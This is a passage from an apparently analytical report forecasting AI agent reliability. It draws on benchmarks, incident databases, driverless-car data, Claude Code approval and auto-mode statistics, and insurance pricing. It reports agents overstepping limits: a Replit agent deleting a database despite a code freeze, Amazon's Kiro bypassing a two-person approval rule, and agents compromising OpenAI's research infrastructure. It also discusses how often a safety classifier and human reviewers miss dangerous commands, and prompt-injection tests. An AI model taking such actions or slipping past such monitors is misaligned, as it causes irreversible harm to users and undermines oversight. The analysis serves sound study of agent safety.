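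The two-band estimate partly supports that claim. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb that Naam criticises, in which every five points double the 80% horizon, that horizon should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. The calculated 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Agents' average performance on real work therefore improved at fairly close to the benchmark pace, and the shortfall was mostly at the higher success rate.

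Ambiguous and unsolvable requests could account for some of this. If a tenth of the requests in both bands were impossible to complete as written, agents could succeed on at most 90% in either band. Dividing OpenAI's percentages by 0.9 and refitting the curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October for the solvable tasks, which is 1.7-fold growth instead of 1.3-fold. The horizon gap still widens, from 3.9 to 6.9.

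Excluding failures caused by muddled instructions makes sense for judging an agent's ability, but it removes failures that matter for judging whether people can stop supervising it. Real clients do send muddled instructions, and a good accountant notices and asks what they meant. An agent that guesses instead will keep causing trouble, even if every failure is arguably the client's fault.

OpenAI also changed the conditions its agents worked under midway through the series. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs, then restored it with significant new restrictions. In August it moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments. An agent that lacks permission to use a tool, or has to wait for a person to approve a step, may count as having failed or needed help. These changes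 could therefore have lowered the rate of unaided success in the later months, especially for launching training runs, but nothing published shows by how much.

Together, these data moderately favour a persistent tail. The chance that the 80% horizon would rise much more slowly than the 50% horizon might be 0.3 if the gaps were closing smoothly and 0.5 if a tail persisted. That likelihood ratio of 0.6 would lower the probability of smooth closure from 50% to about 38%. A lower ratio would be hard to defend while the mix of tasks is uncontrolled and the evidence comes mostly from one company. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed.

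### Checks that don't depend on a classifier

A software company's code history is another record of agents' success. It shows which changes the people responsible for the code merged (accepted into the shared code) and which they later reverted (took out again), often because the change broke something.

But the merge rate also depends on the reviewer. Reviewers with ten times as many changes to read may reject more out of caution or accept more after a quick look. Reverts are better evidence of failure because they happen after the change has taken effect. Even so, engineers often fix a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it, and some faults take months to appear. Recent changes will therefore look safer than old ones unless the comparison counts reverts over the same number of weeks after each merge.

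A steady revert rate is ambiguous for the same reason as a steady success rate. If 2% of agents' changes are reverted in both January and July, the agents may have stopped improving, or they may have moved from small fixes to large ones with the same risk of a revert. A useful comparison would use changes of similar size and purpose, and count later repairs as well as reverts.

Corrections to published work provide a similar record outside programming. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. More corrections followed later that month. Some errors reached publication even though mathematics is unusually easy to check and many of the results came with formal versions of their proofs.

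These corrections don't give an error rate, because a manuscript without a correction may be right or may not have had a careful reader. But they show how one rare mistake can spoil several pieces of work. If an agent set up a client's accounts with the wrong tax treatment, every later month that relied on that setup would be wrong too, and the year's failure count would depend on whether someone counted the one mistake or the twelve wrong months.

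### Predictions for a fixed set of tasks

Smooth closure and a persistent tail would produce similar results on long tasks for the next year or so, but different results on short ones. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold in the two-to-four-hour band and 3.6-fold in the four-to-eight-hour band. If the odds triple in both bands by May 2027, with the task mix held fixed, the odds on short tasks should also triple under smooth closure, but under a persistent tail they might only repeat the 1.3-fold rise that the two-band fit implies for 16-minute tasks.

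| Task length | October 2026 | May 2027, smooth closure | May 2027, persistent tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 hours | 35% | 62% | 62% |
| 2–4 hours | 46% | 72% | 72% |
| 16 minutes | 80% (extrapolated) | 92% | 84% |

Another reported success rate on long tasks, even one as high as 72%, would therefore barely help to distinguish between the forecasts. A few hundred short tasks would be enough to tell a 92% success rate from 84%, and OpenAI's researchers presumably give agents many more than that every month. The real October rate for short tasks may not be 80%, so the comparison should start from a measured rate and test whether the odds of success triple from there.

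If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, agents should also improve at the kinds of work they now do badly. Their odds of success are about 11 times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing inference code. If the odds for inference code also triple every seven months, agents should succeed on 79% of those tasks by about the start of 2028. If their success rate by then is 95% for monitoring but still below 50% for inference code, a persistent tail becomes much more likely, even if the average across all work is excellent.

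Under both forecasts, the intervention rate should fall at first. In October, agents failed or needed help on 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Smooth closure implies a fall to 28% by May 2027, if the odds of success triple by then, and to 2% or less by the end of 2030. If a long tail of failures persists, the rate would drop quickly as agents stopped making common mistakes, then level off above 5%.

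Interpreting that number requires a record of why people stepped in. Approving a purchase, changing the goal halfway through and correcting a mistake are all interventions, but only the last is necessarily a failure of the agent. The causes of the corrections matter too, since many problems that each occur once would look much more like Karpathy's tail than a few recurring ones.

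## Incident records and the severity of rare failures

A success rate counts every failure once, whatever it costs. Suppose the bookkeeping firm also lets its agent pay invoices. In 1% of tasks the agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as putting an expense in the wrong category, which takes $50 of an accountant's time to fix. In one task in 10,000 it sends $100,000 to the wrong account, and the firm can't get the money back. The expected loss per task is

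0.01 × $50 + 0.0001 × $100,000 = $0.50 + $10 = $10.50

A new model then cuts ordinary mistakes to 0.1% of tasks but makes the expensive one just as often:

0.001 × $50 + 0.0001 × $100,000 = $0.05 + $10 = $10.05

The agent now fails about one-ninth as often, but the expected loss has fallen by only 4%. If an accountant can check each task for $5 and catch both kinds of mistake, the checks are worth paying for with either model. Without the $100,000 mistake, each check would be worth at most 50 cents. Whether supervision can end therefore depends on the rare loss, which an agent could still cause while passing the 2030 test of 98% success.

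The firm could easily miss the problem, because the agent has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a large loss. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 30,000 tasks without a large loss to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Making payments recallable might be a cheaper fix. If the same mistake then cost $1,000, the expected loss with the new model would be 15 cents, although the agent would be no more reliable.

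Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Benchmarks can measure the severity of simulated harm only, so evidence about real losses has to come from incident records.

### What public databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects mostly news reports that volunteers submit. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Of the 148 numbers added from May through July, only 11 were in the group covering agents and cybersecurity. The OECD's monitor is much larger because software selects its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the service it uses processes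 over 150,000 news articles a day. By September the OECD site listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, and it counts an event as a hazard if it could have led to harm.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched the AIID and another public repository, AIAAIC, and found 695 cases in which an agent failed people who were using or encountering it. Their definition of an agent is broad, and in 453 of the cases a person took part at every step, often by talking to a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement. A random sample of 280 records that their search had left out contained 23 more cases, which suggests that the search missed about 230.

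*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller catalogue that separates real harm from demonstrations. It contains 487 records collected up to early September 2026. Reports of vulnerabilities or research demonstrations make up 285 of them, and only five of those involved real harm. The 92 failures that no attacker triggered are the most relevant to reliability, and 87 of them did real harm. Kumar and colleagues' employer sells agent-security products, so it has some commercial interest in how people see such incidents.

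*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists what must happen before an incident enters any of these databases. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it relevant. Dramatic failures that make news in English usually end up in the databases, but a firm that loses $100,000 to a misdirected payment has little reason to tell a reporter.

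Individual editors also influence which incidents are recorded. Atherton looked into AI-generated election videos in Kosovo and then searched for older cases, which added a cluster of Kosovo incidents to the database. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Severity is harder to record than the incident itself. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to rate AIID incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two human experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts' initial agreement was low.

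Even perfect ratings on this scale couldn't show what share of losses came from the largest events, because nobody knows how many level-2 incidents add up to one at level 4. Calculating that share requires measuring losses in money or some other common unit. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' financial disclosures, also had difficulty measuring losses. When a company disclosed nothing relevant, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had withheld the cost. Insurers' claims files may eventually have better figures.

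### Counts without exposure

Exposure is the amount of agent activity over which someone counts failures. Without it, a count of incidents can't show whether agents are becoming more reliable. The number of new records in a year is roughly

tasks × serious failures per task × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose agents did 100 million tasks last year and 500 million this year, while the serious failure rate fell from ten per million tasks to five. The number of serious failures would have risen from 1,000 to 2,500. If the share of those failures recorded in the database fell from 5% to 2% because journalists had lost interest, the database would have gained 50 records in each year, reflecting neither the lower rate nor the higher total.

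Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AIID incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. But AI use also grew, and the chance of an incident being reported probably changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention to AI increases reporting, while familiarity reduces it by making each incident less newsworthy. According to the paper, underreporting is probably much the larger effect.

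Mengesha and colleagues worked through a chatbot case in which the number of harmful conversations rose while their rate fell. The same method would work for agents. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose by about 70%, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Matching AIID records went from two to 12, so anyone relying on the database would have seen a sixfold increase.

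These estimates are rough and depend heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own users. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

A falling share doesn't by itself show that failures are becoming less common, because the total may have grown. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of AI news, but a year with more product launches would produce the same result. MIT finds that the share of reported incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud rose. If reliability failures stayed at 40 a year while all incidents grew from 100 to 200, their share would fall from 40% to 20%.

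### What a useful record contains

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data the business ran on. The founder had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but the agent still had permission to make changes. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one.

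If the record included only the instruction, this would look purely like a failure to obey. Recording the permission too suggests a fix that doesn't depend on a better model, such as blocking write access during a freeze. The same distinction applies to a 2025 outage at Amazon, which Wang and colleagues also describe. An agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, and most of the people affected had never used the agent.

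The harm an incident causes often depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it.

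From these cases, a useful record would include:

- the instruction, including anything the user had forbidden
- the permissions the agent had, and which actions needed approval
- the harm, in money or hours where possible, and who suffered it
- whether anyone could undo the action, and how long that took
- the number of similar tasks the agent had done

Existing incident records rarely contain enough detail to judge severity. Kumar and colleagues left reversibility and financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources reported them, and they could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 records. As a result, a deletion fixed from a backup in an hour can look the same in the data as one that closes a business.

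AI laboratories also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents under evaluation affected real systems outside the test. These incidents show what agents can do with weak restrictions, but they are little evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary work.

### Disengagements and crashes in driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best precedent because companies recorded how far the cars drove. In California, companies testing them had to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, since a company that drives more has more chances to disengage.

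Disengagements per mile fell for Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but the monthly figures were so scattered that this could have been chance. Waymo later announced 100 million fully autonomous miles by July 2025 and over 200 million by February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A forecaster looking only at the disengagement trend would have had little reason to expect that growth.

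Disengagement counts for self-driving cars were misleading because they measured how often safety drivers took over, not harm. Taking over out of caution counts the same as taking over to prevent a serious collision. The rate also depends on which roads a company chooses and how nervous its drivers are. An AI agent's intervention rate has the same weakness because it depends on how closely people supervise the agent.

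Crashes per million miles measure harm directly and can be compared with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. A fleet can estimate its rate of minor crashes fairly early because they are common, but estimating the rate of rare, severe crashes takes far longer. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Even Waymo's 200 million miles would be too few, so a fleet could have a good record on minor crashes while its fatal crash rate remained uncertain.

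Crash rates also miss some failures. Atherton's list of AIID records includes Waymo cars that reportedly entered light-rail tracks, closed construction zones and a flooded road, and one that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Supporters of the persistent-tail forecast have these kinds of unusual situations in mind. But after so many miles, some strange incidents are likely however safe the cars are, so a list of them can't show whether the tail is shrinking.

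### What the forecasts predict for serious failures

Suppose the invoice agent's ordinary failures fall tenfold over the next few years. If the reliability gap is closing smoothly, large losses should fall by about the same factor. The table shows the extreme case of a persistent tail, in which large losses don't fall at all.

| Per million agent tasks | Now | Smooth closure | Persistent tail |
|---|---|---|---|
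| Ordinary failures ($50) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large losses ($100,000) | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of total loss from large losses | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Expected loss per task | $10.50 | $1.05 | $10.05 |

If use grew tenfold over the same period, the number of large losses would stay the same under smooth closure and rise tenfold under a persistent tail. A flat count of serious incidents could therefore be a sign of improving reliability.

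With exposure data, firms could soon tell these cases apart. If they pooled 30,000 tasks, they would expect 0.3 large losses under smooth closure and three under a persistent tail. Seeing none would be about 15 times more likely under smooth closure than under a persistent tail. Real catastrophic failures may be much rarer than one in 10,000, though, and distinguishing the cases would then require correspondingly more tasks.

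The share of losses from the largest events is a weaker indicator, because a single event can account for most of a year's losses. It also depends on what people allow agents to do. If firms raise an agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $100,000, the worst losses grow even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Tighter permissions reduce the worst losses, and might let people stop supervising some tasks even if the persistent-tail forecast is still true of the agents themselves.

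The causes of new incidents may be more informative, because a long tail of rare problems would keep producing incidents with new causes. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 60 causes had appeared only once in 200 incidents, that chance would be about 30%. It should fall as the record grows if reliability gaps are closing smoothly, and stay high if they persist in a long tail.

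Wang and colleagues found some evidence that failures repeat. All 23 incidents that their original search had missed fitted their existing 12 types of failure. With only 23 cases, though, up to about 12% of missed incidents could still be of a new type. The types are also very broad, and one of them, insufficient control, covers both Replit's deletion of a database and an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat. Many unrelated bugs could fit under that heading, so developers would need a finer list of causes to test the forecast. News coverage has the opposite bias and makes failures look more varied than they are, because journalists prefer novel failures to repeated ones.

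Current incident data should change the relative odds of the two forecasts only slightly, because almost any trend in incident counts is about as likely under one as under the other.

### Mandatory reports that could help

Driverless-car crash rates combine crash reports that US regulators require with mileage that companies publish. New laws are beginning to require incident reports for AI agents, but not data on how much the agents are used.

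Mengesha and colleagues describe the main incident-reporting obligations as of May 2026. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had moved its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so those reports may be a year or more away. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. New York's similarly narrow RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

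Most agent failures would fall outside the state laws. A database deletion like Replit's would probably be too small to qualify, and a misdirected $100,000 payment certainly would be. Neither state requires developers' reports to be public, and the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive.

The EU reports could still help show whether new incidents have the same causes as earlier ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events behind each serious incident and analyze its root cause.

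The EU is also the most likely source of exposure figures, because its rules require providers to collect data on how their systems perform after release. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls as the equivalent of miles. Model providers could count tool calls fairly easily, but they often can't see what happened in a customer's systems afterwards. Calculating a failure rate would therefore require usage figures from the provider and loss figures from the customer for the same tasks.

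## How much work people delegate without supervision

Unsupervised delegation means handing work to an agent without a person reviewing its actions or output before they take effect. It could be an indicator of reliability because people who use agents every day see failures that never reach a benchmark or an incident database, and they may stop checking an agent's work after learning that checks rarely find anything. But people also stop checking for reasons unrelated to reliability, and most published figures don't measure unsupervised delegation.

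### Four things people call autonomy

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent works on a client's books for three hours while the accountant is away, so its running time is three hours. The agent has automatic approval if it can open files and run commands without asking each time. The accountant accepts output unread if the books go to the client without the accountant opening them. The agent has authority over irreversible actions if the firm lets it pay suppliers from an account where payments can't be recalled.

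Any of these can increase without the others. An agent can run all night on a copy of the client's data, with automatic approval for every action, and do no harm if the accountant reads the result in the morning. The only direct signs that someone trusts the agent in rare cases are accepting its output unread and giving it authority over irreversible actions, because a rare failure then does damage before anyone sees it.

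The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by developers rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. Whether an agent must ask before making a payment, for example, may not reflect how reliable it is. Software automatically records an agent's running time and approvals, but it rarely records whether anyone read the output.

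### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed public data on approvals come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic analysed interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of about a million tool calls from customers' own agents. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying records, so Claude classified them.

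A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. They got somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

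Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Manual approval was the default, so these users had chosen to turn it off. The heavier users may have learned to trust the agent, but they were also unusual. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five a day. Anyone who quit after a bad experience would be missing from that group.

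Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble rather than approving each step. That seems right, but it makes interruptions hard to interpret as failures. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help.

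Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence that supervision falls as performance improves, though these staff work at the company that makes the tool.

Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls from customers' agents appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 0.8% figure is not very reassuring, because a single irreversible call can make the outcome of a whole task irreversible. If the bookkeeping agent made 124 harmless calls to read and match invoices and then one final payment on each job, 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible, but every job would have an irreversible outcome. A more useful figure would be the share of tasks that include an irreversible action no person approved.

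Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Task experts got about 3,200 words per prompt, and novices got 600. At four prompts a session, many users probably don't read all of this output, but Anthropic did not measure reading. It also left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity and which probably contains much of the unreviewed work.

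### Auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

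Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that manual review had stopped working. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they are asked for permission too often. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

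Anthropic tested manual review by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, without putting anything at risk. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
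|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have caught six of the 116 it missed, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

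The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake. Someone might check a command more carefully if it could delete their employer's database. But fatigue did make the testers less careful. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The technology writer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still let 11% of the harmful actions through. He also wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than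 0.1% succeeded against its latest models even without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of what auto mode's classifier adds. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The 11% is a share of dangerous actions, so it can't be converted into a failure rate across all actions without knowing how often agents attempt something dangerous. The testers missed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If auto mode led people to delegate 7.8 times as many equally risky actions to agents, the total number of harmful actions would return to its original level.

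Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Some of this difference could be a selection effect, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research helped reduce the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% in a test with synthetic attacks designed to fool it. Anthropic warns against applying that number to ordinary use.

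Blocked actions may be more informative than any of these tests. In one session at Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to kill processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Near misses like this are more common than actual losses, so a drop in serious blocks per million actions could show much sooner that rare failures are declining. To make the counts comparable, Anthropic would have to keep the classifier fixed or rerun each new version on old sessions.

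### Why a new default breaks the series

Since 14 August, Claude Code has approved actions automatically by default for new users. Before then, users had to change a setting to get automatic approval. If 30% of sessions ran with full automatic approval before the change, and people accepted the new default in 80% of the rest, the share would rise to 86% without any change in the agent or in anyone's trust in it.

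The meaning of automatic approval has also changed. A user who switches from bypassing every check to auto mode gets more supervision, though from a model. Auto mode even sets aside users' own rules if they are broad enough to let any code run. A chart that combined both kinds of automatic approval would show no change for this user.

The break affects new and experienced users differently, because people who had pinned a default kept it, so a comparison between the two groups after August would partly reflect when they signed up. A better measure would be a new series that tracks how often people switch back to manual approval, and for what kinds of work. Companies' decisions would be especially useful to track, because Anthropic planned to email administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations, giving each the chance to keep it or turn it off.

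The 2030 test rules out only human help, so an agent and its classifier can count as one system. Auto mode could therefore help reliability gaps close smoothly even if the underlying model kept attempting the same rare but disastrous actions.

### Running time and human review

Figures for total running time are also widely quoted, but they don't show whether anyone reads the agents' work. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. By October it used 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The August and October figures have different denominators, so they don't form a trend.

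eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that agent-workdays add up the running time of parallel agents, including subagents started by other agents, and don't measure output. They can still be used to estimate how closely a researcher could supervise the agents. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 64 agent-hours per working day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have seven and a half minutes to check each agent-hour. In May there were fewer than six agent-hours per working day, so one person could have watched them all.

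People can still check an agent's results without watching it work. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, but some researchers described part of the agents' output as "AI slop" that needed close review before they used it at scale. People can evidently use agents heavily while distrusting their output, which is consistent with the low success rates on longer tasks.

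Surveys can measure supervision directly, but the best one is already a year old. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to evaluate the output. Teams often gave agents read-only access or made them work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage.

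This survey comes closer to measuring unreviewed output and authority to take irreversible actions, but only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. The sample leaned toward people in the researchers' professional networks, and the answers reflect the models available in 2025. Repeating the survey with the same questions would take little effort. However, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think oversight may last as a deliberate design choice, so a high share of human review would not necessarily mean that agents are still unreliable.

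### Reasons to stop checking

A firm that weighs only costs should drop a review once it costs more than the losses it prevents:

cost of review > expected loss per task × share of losses the review catches

The agent that pays invoices has an expected loss of $10.50 per task, so a $5 review that catches every error is worth keeping. The table shows four changes, any one of which would make the review cost more than it saves. The catch rates come from Anthropic's coding study, so they are only illustrative for invoices.

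| Change | Expected loss before review | Loss that a $5 review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Payments become recallable, so a large mistake costs $1,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| The accountant gets tired and catches only 13.6% | $10.50 | $1.43 |
| An automated check stops 89% of losses first | $1.16 | $1.16 |
| The agent makes every kind of mistake a tenth as often | $1.05 | $1.05 |

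The firm stops reviewing its payments after any of the four changes, so all four look the same in usage data, but only the last involves a better agent. When the accountant is tired, the firm is right to stop reviewing, although it still loses $10.50 per task. A rise in unreviewed work can therefore mean that agents have become reliable or that people have become bad at reviewing their work.

Competition can push firms to drop reviews that are worth keeping. A rival that skips the $5 check can charge less, and if it processes 1,000 invoices a year, it has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a large loss. Its clients and competitors could easily conclude that the check was a waste of money.

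Delegation can also lag behind reliability. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, says that a new record on METR's tasks won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Habits change slowly, a regulator may require an accountant's signature, and an insurer may insist on human review, so review can continue even if it finds no errors.

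Anthropic concludes from its own data that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. This may be true for typical tasks, but a user who keeps checking to guard against a one-in-10,000 disaster isn't necessarily underestimating the agent. Neither the length of turns nor the average success rate can show whether that caution is excessive.

Growth in delegation is weak evidence that reliability gaps are closing smoothly. The increases reported so far might have had a probability of 0.8 if the gaps are closing smoothly and 0.7 if a long tail persists. That likelihood ratio of about 1.14 would raise the probability of smooth closure from 50% to 53%.

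### What each forecast predicts

The total share of work that nobody reviews could reach 90% under either forecast, since most tasks have low stakes. The forecasts differ in how far unreviewed work spreads to tasks where failure is expensive. If a $5 review catches every failure, skipping it makes sense only when the failure rate times the cost of a failure is below $5. The failure rates below are assumptions.

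| | Failure rate | Costliest failure for which skipping the review makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | $500 |
| Later, smooth closure | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| Later, persistent tail | 0.5% | $1,000 |

If reliability gaps close smoothly, each tenfold fall in failures lets people delegate tasks with ten times as much at stake without review. If a long tail of failures persists, unreviewed work spreads quickly through low-stakes, reversible tasks and then stalls. Companies' approval limits would be a good indicator of which is happening. If firms that let an agent pay up to $500 without approval raise the limit to $5,000 and then $50,000, with no new way of recalling payments and no rise in losses per task, that would be evidence of smooth closure.

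As long as people review everything, review time limits how many tasks each person can supervise. The bookkeeping firm spends 55 hours a month on reviews and repairs for 50 companies. With a perfect agent and the same reviews, it would spend 25 hours, so each accountant could handle at most 2.2 times as many clients. To exceed that limit, the firm would have to review faster or leave some books unread. If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, the number of clients per accountant should pass the limit while losses per client keep falling. If a long tail of failures persists, the number should either stay near the limit or pass it while more bad books reach clients.

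Losses may take years to appear, so firms would need to audit a random sample of the work they no longer read. Some teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed already have a model score each output, then have people review those with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest. If 300 randomly chosen unread outputs contain no errors, the error rate across all unread outputs is probably below 1%.

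People may also resume supervising agents after a serious failure. If reliability gaps are closing smoothly, this should happen less often per task, and firms should be able to lift the restrictions they added once they fix the cause. If a long tail of failures persists, new kinds of failure should keep leading firms to add checks, many of them permanent.

Events at OpenAI show that aggregate data could easily hide a return to supervision. OpenAI restricted its research environment in July because of an incident, then restricted its Astra model further on 7 August. In the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI imposed the August restrictions because Astra might have dangerous cyber capabilities, not because it had become less reliable, so data showing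 a return to supervision also need to include the reason for it.

A reversal of the auto mode default would be much stronger evidence than its adoption was. Suppose serious accidental losses have a 5% chance of forcing Anthropic to make manual approval the default again by the end of 2027 if reliability gaps are closing smoothly, and a 15% chance if they persist in a long tail. A reversal would then lower the probability of smooth closure from 50% to 25%, while no reversal by that date would raise it only to about 53%.

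## Insurance terms for agent errors

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes loses money if it underestimates how often the expensive ones happen. Insurance terms could therefore reveal a lot about rare failures, which benchmarks hardly measure. But the terms currently depend mostly on how little insurers know about agents and how many of their clients use the same few models.

### How a premium is built

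A premium starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. Insurers add a loading (an extra charge) for uncertainty, since their estimate of that chance may be too low. They add another loading for accumulation, where one cause produces losses at many clients at once, and then include their costs and profit.

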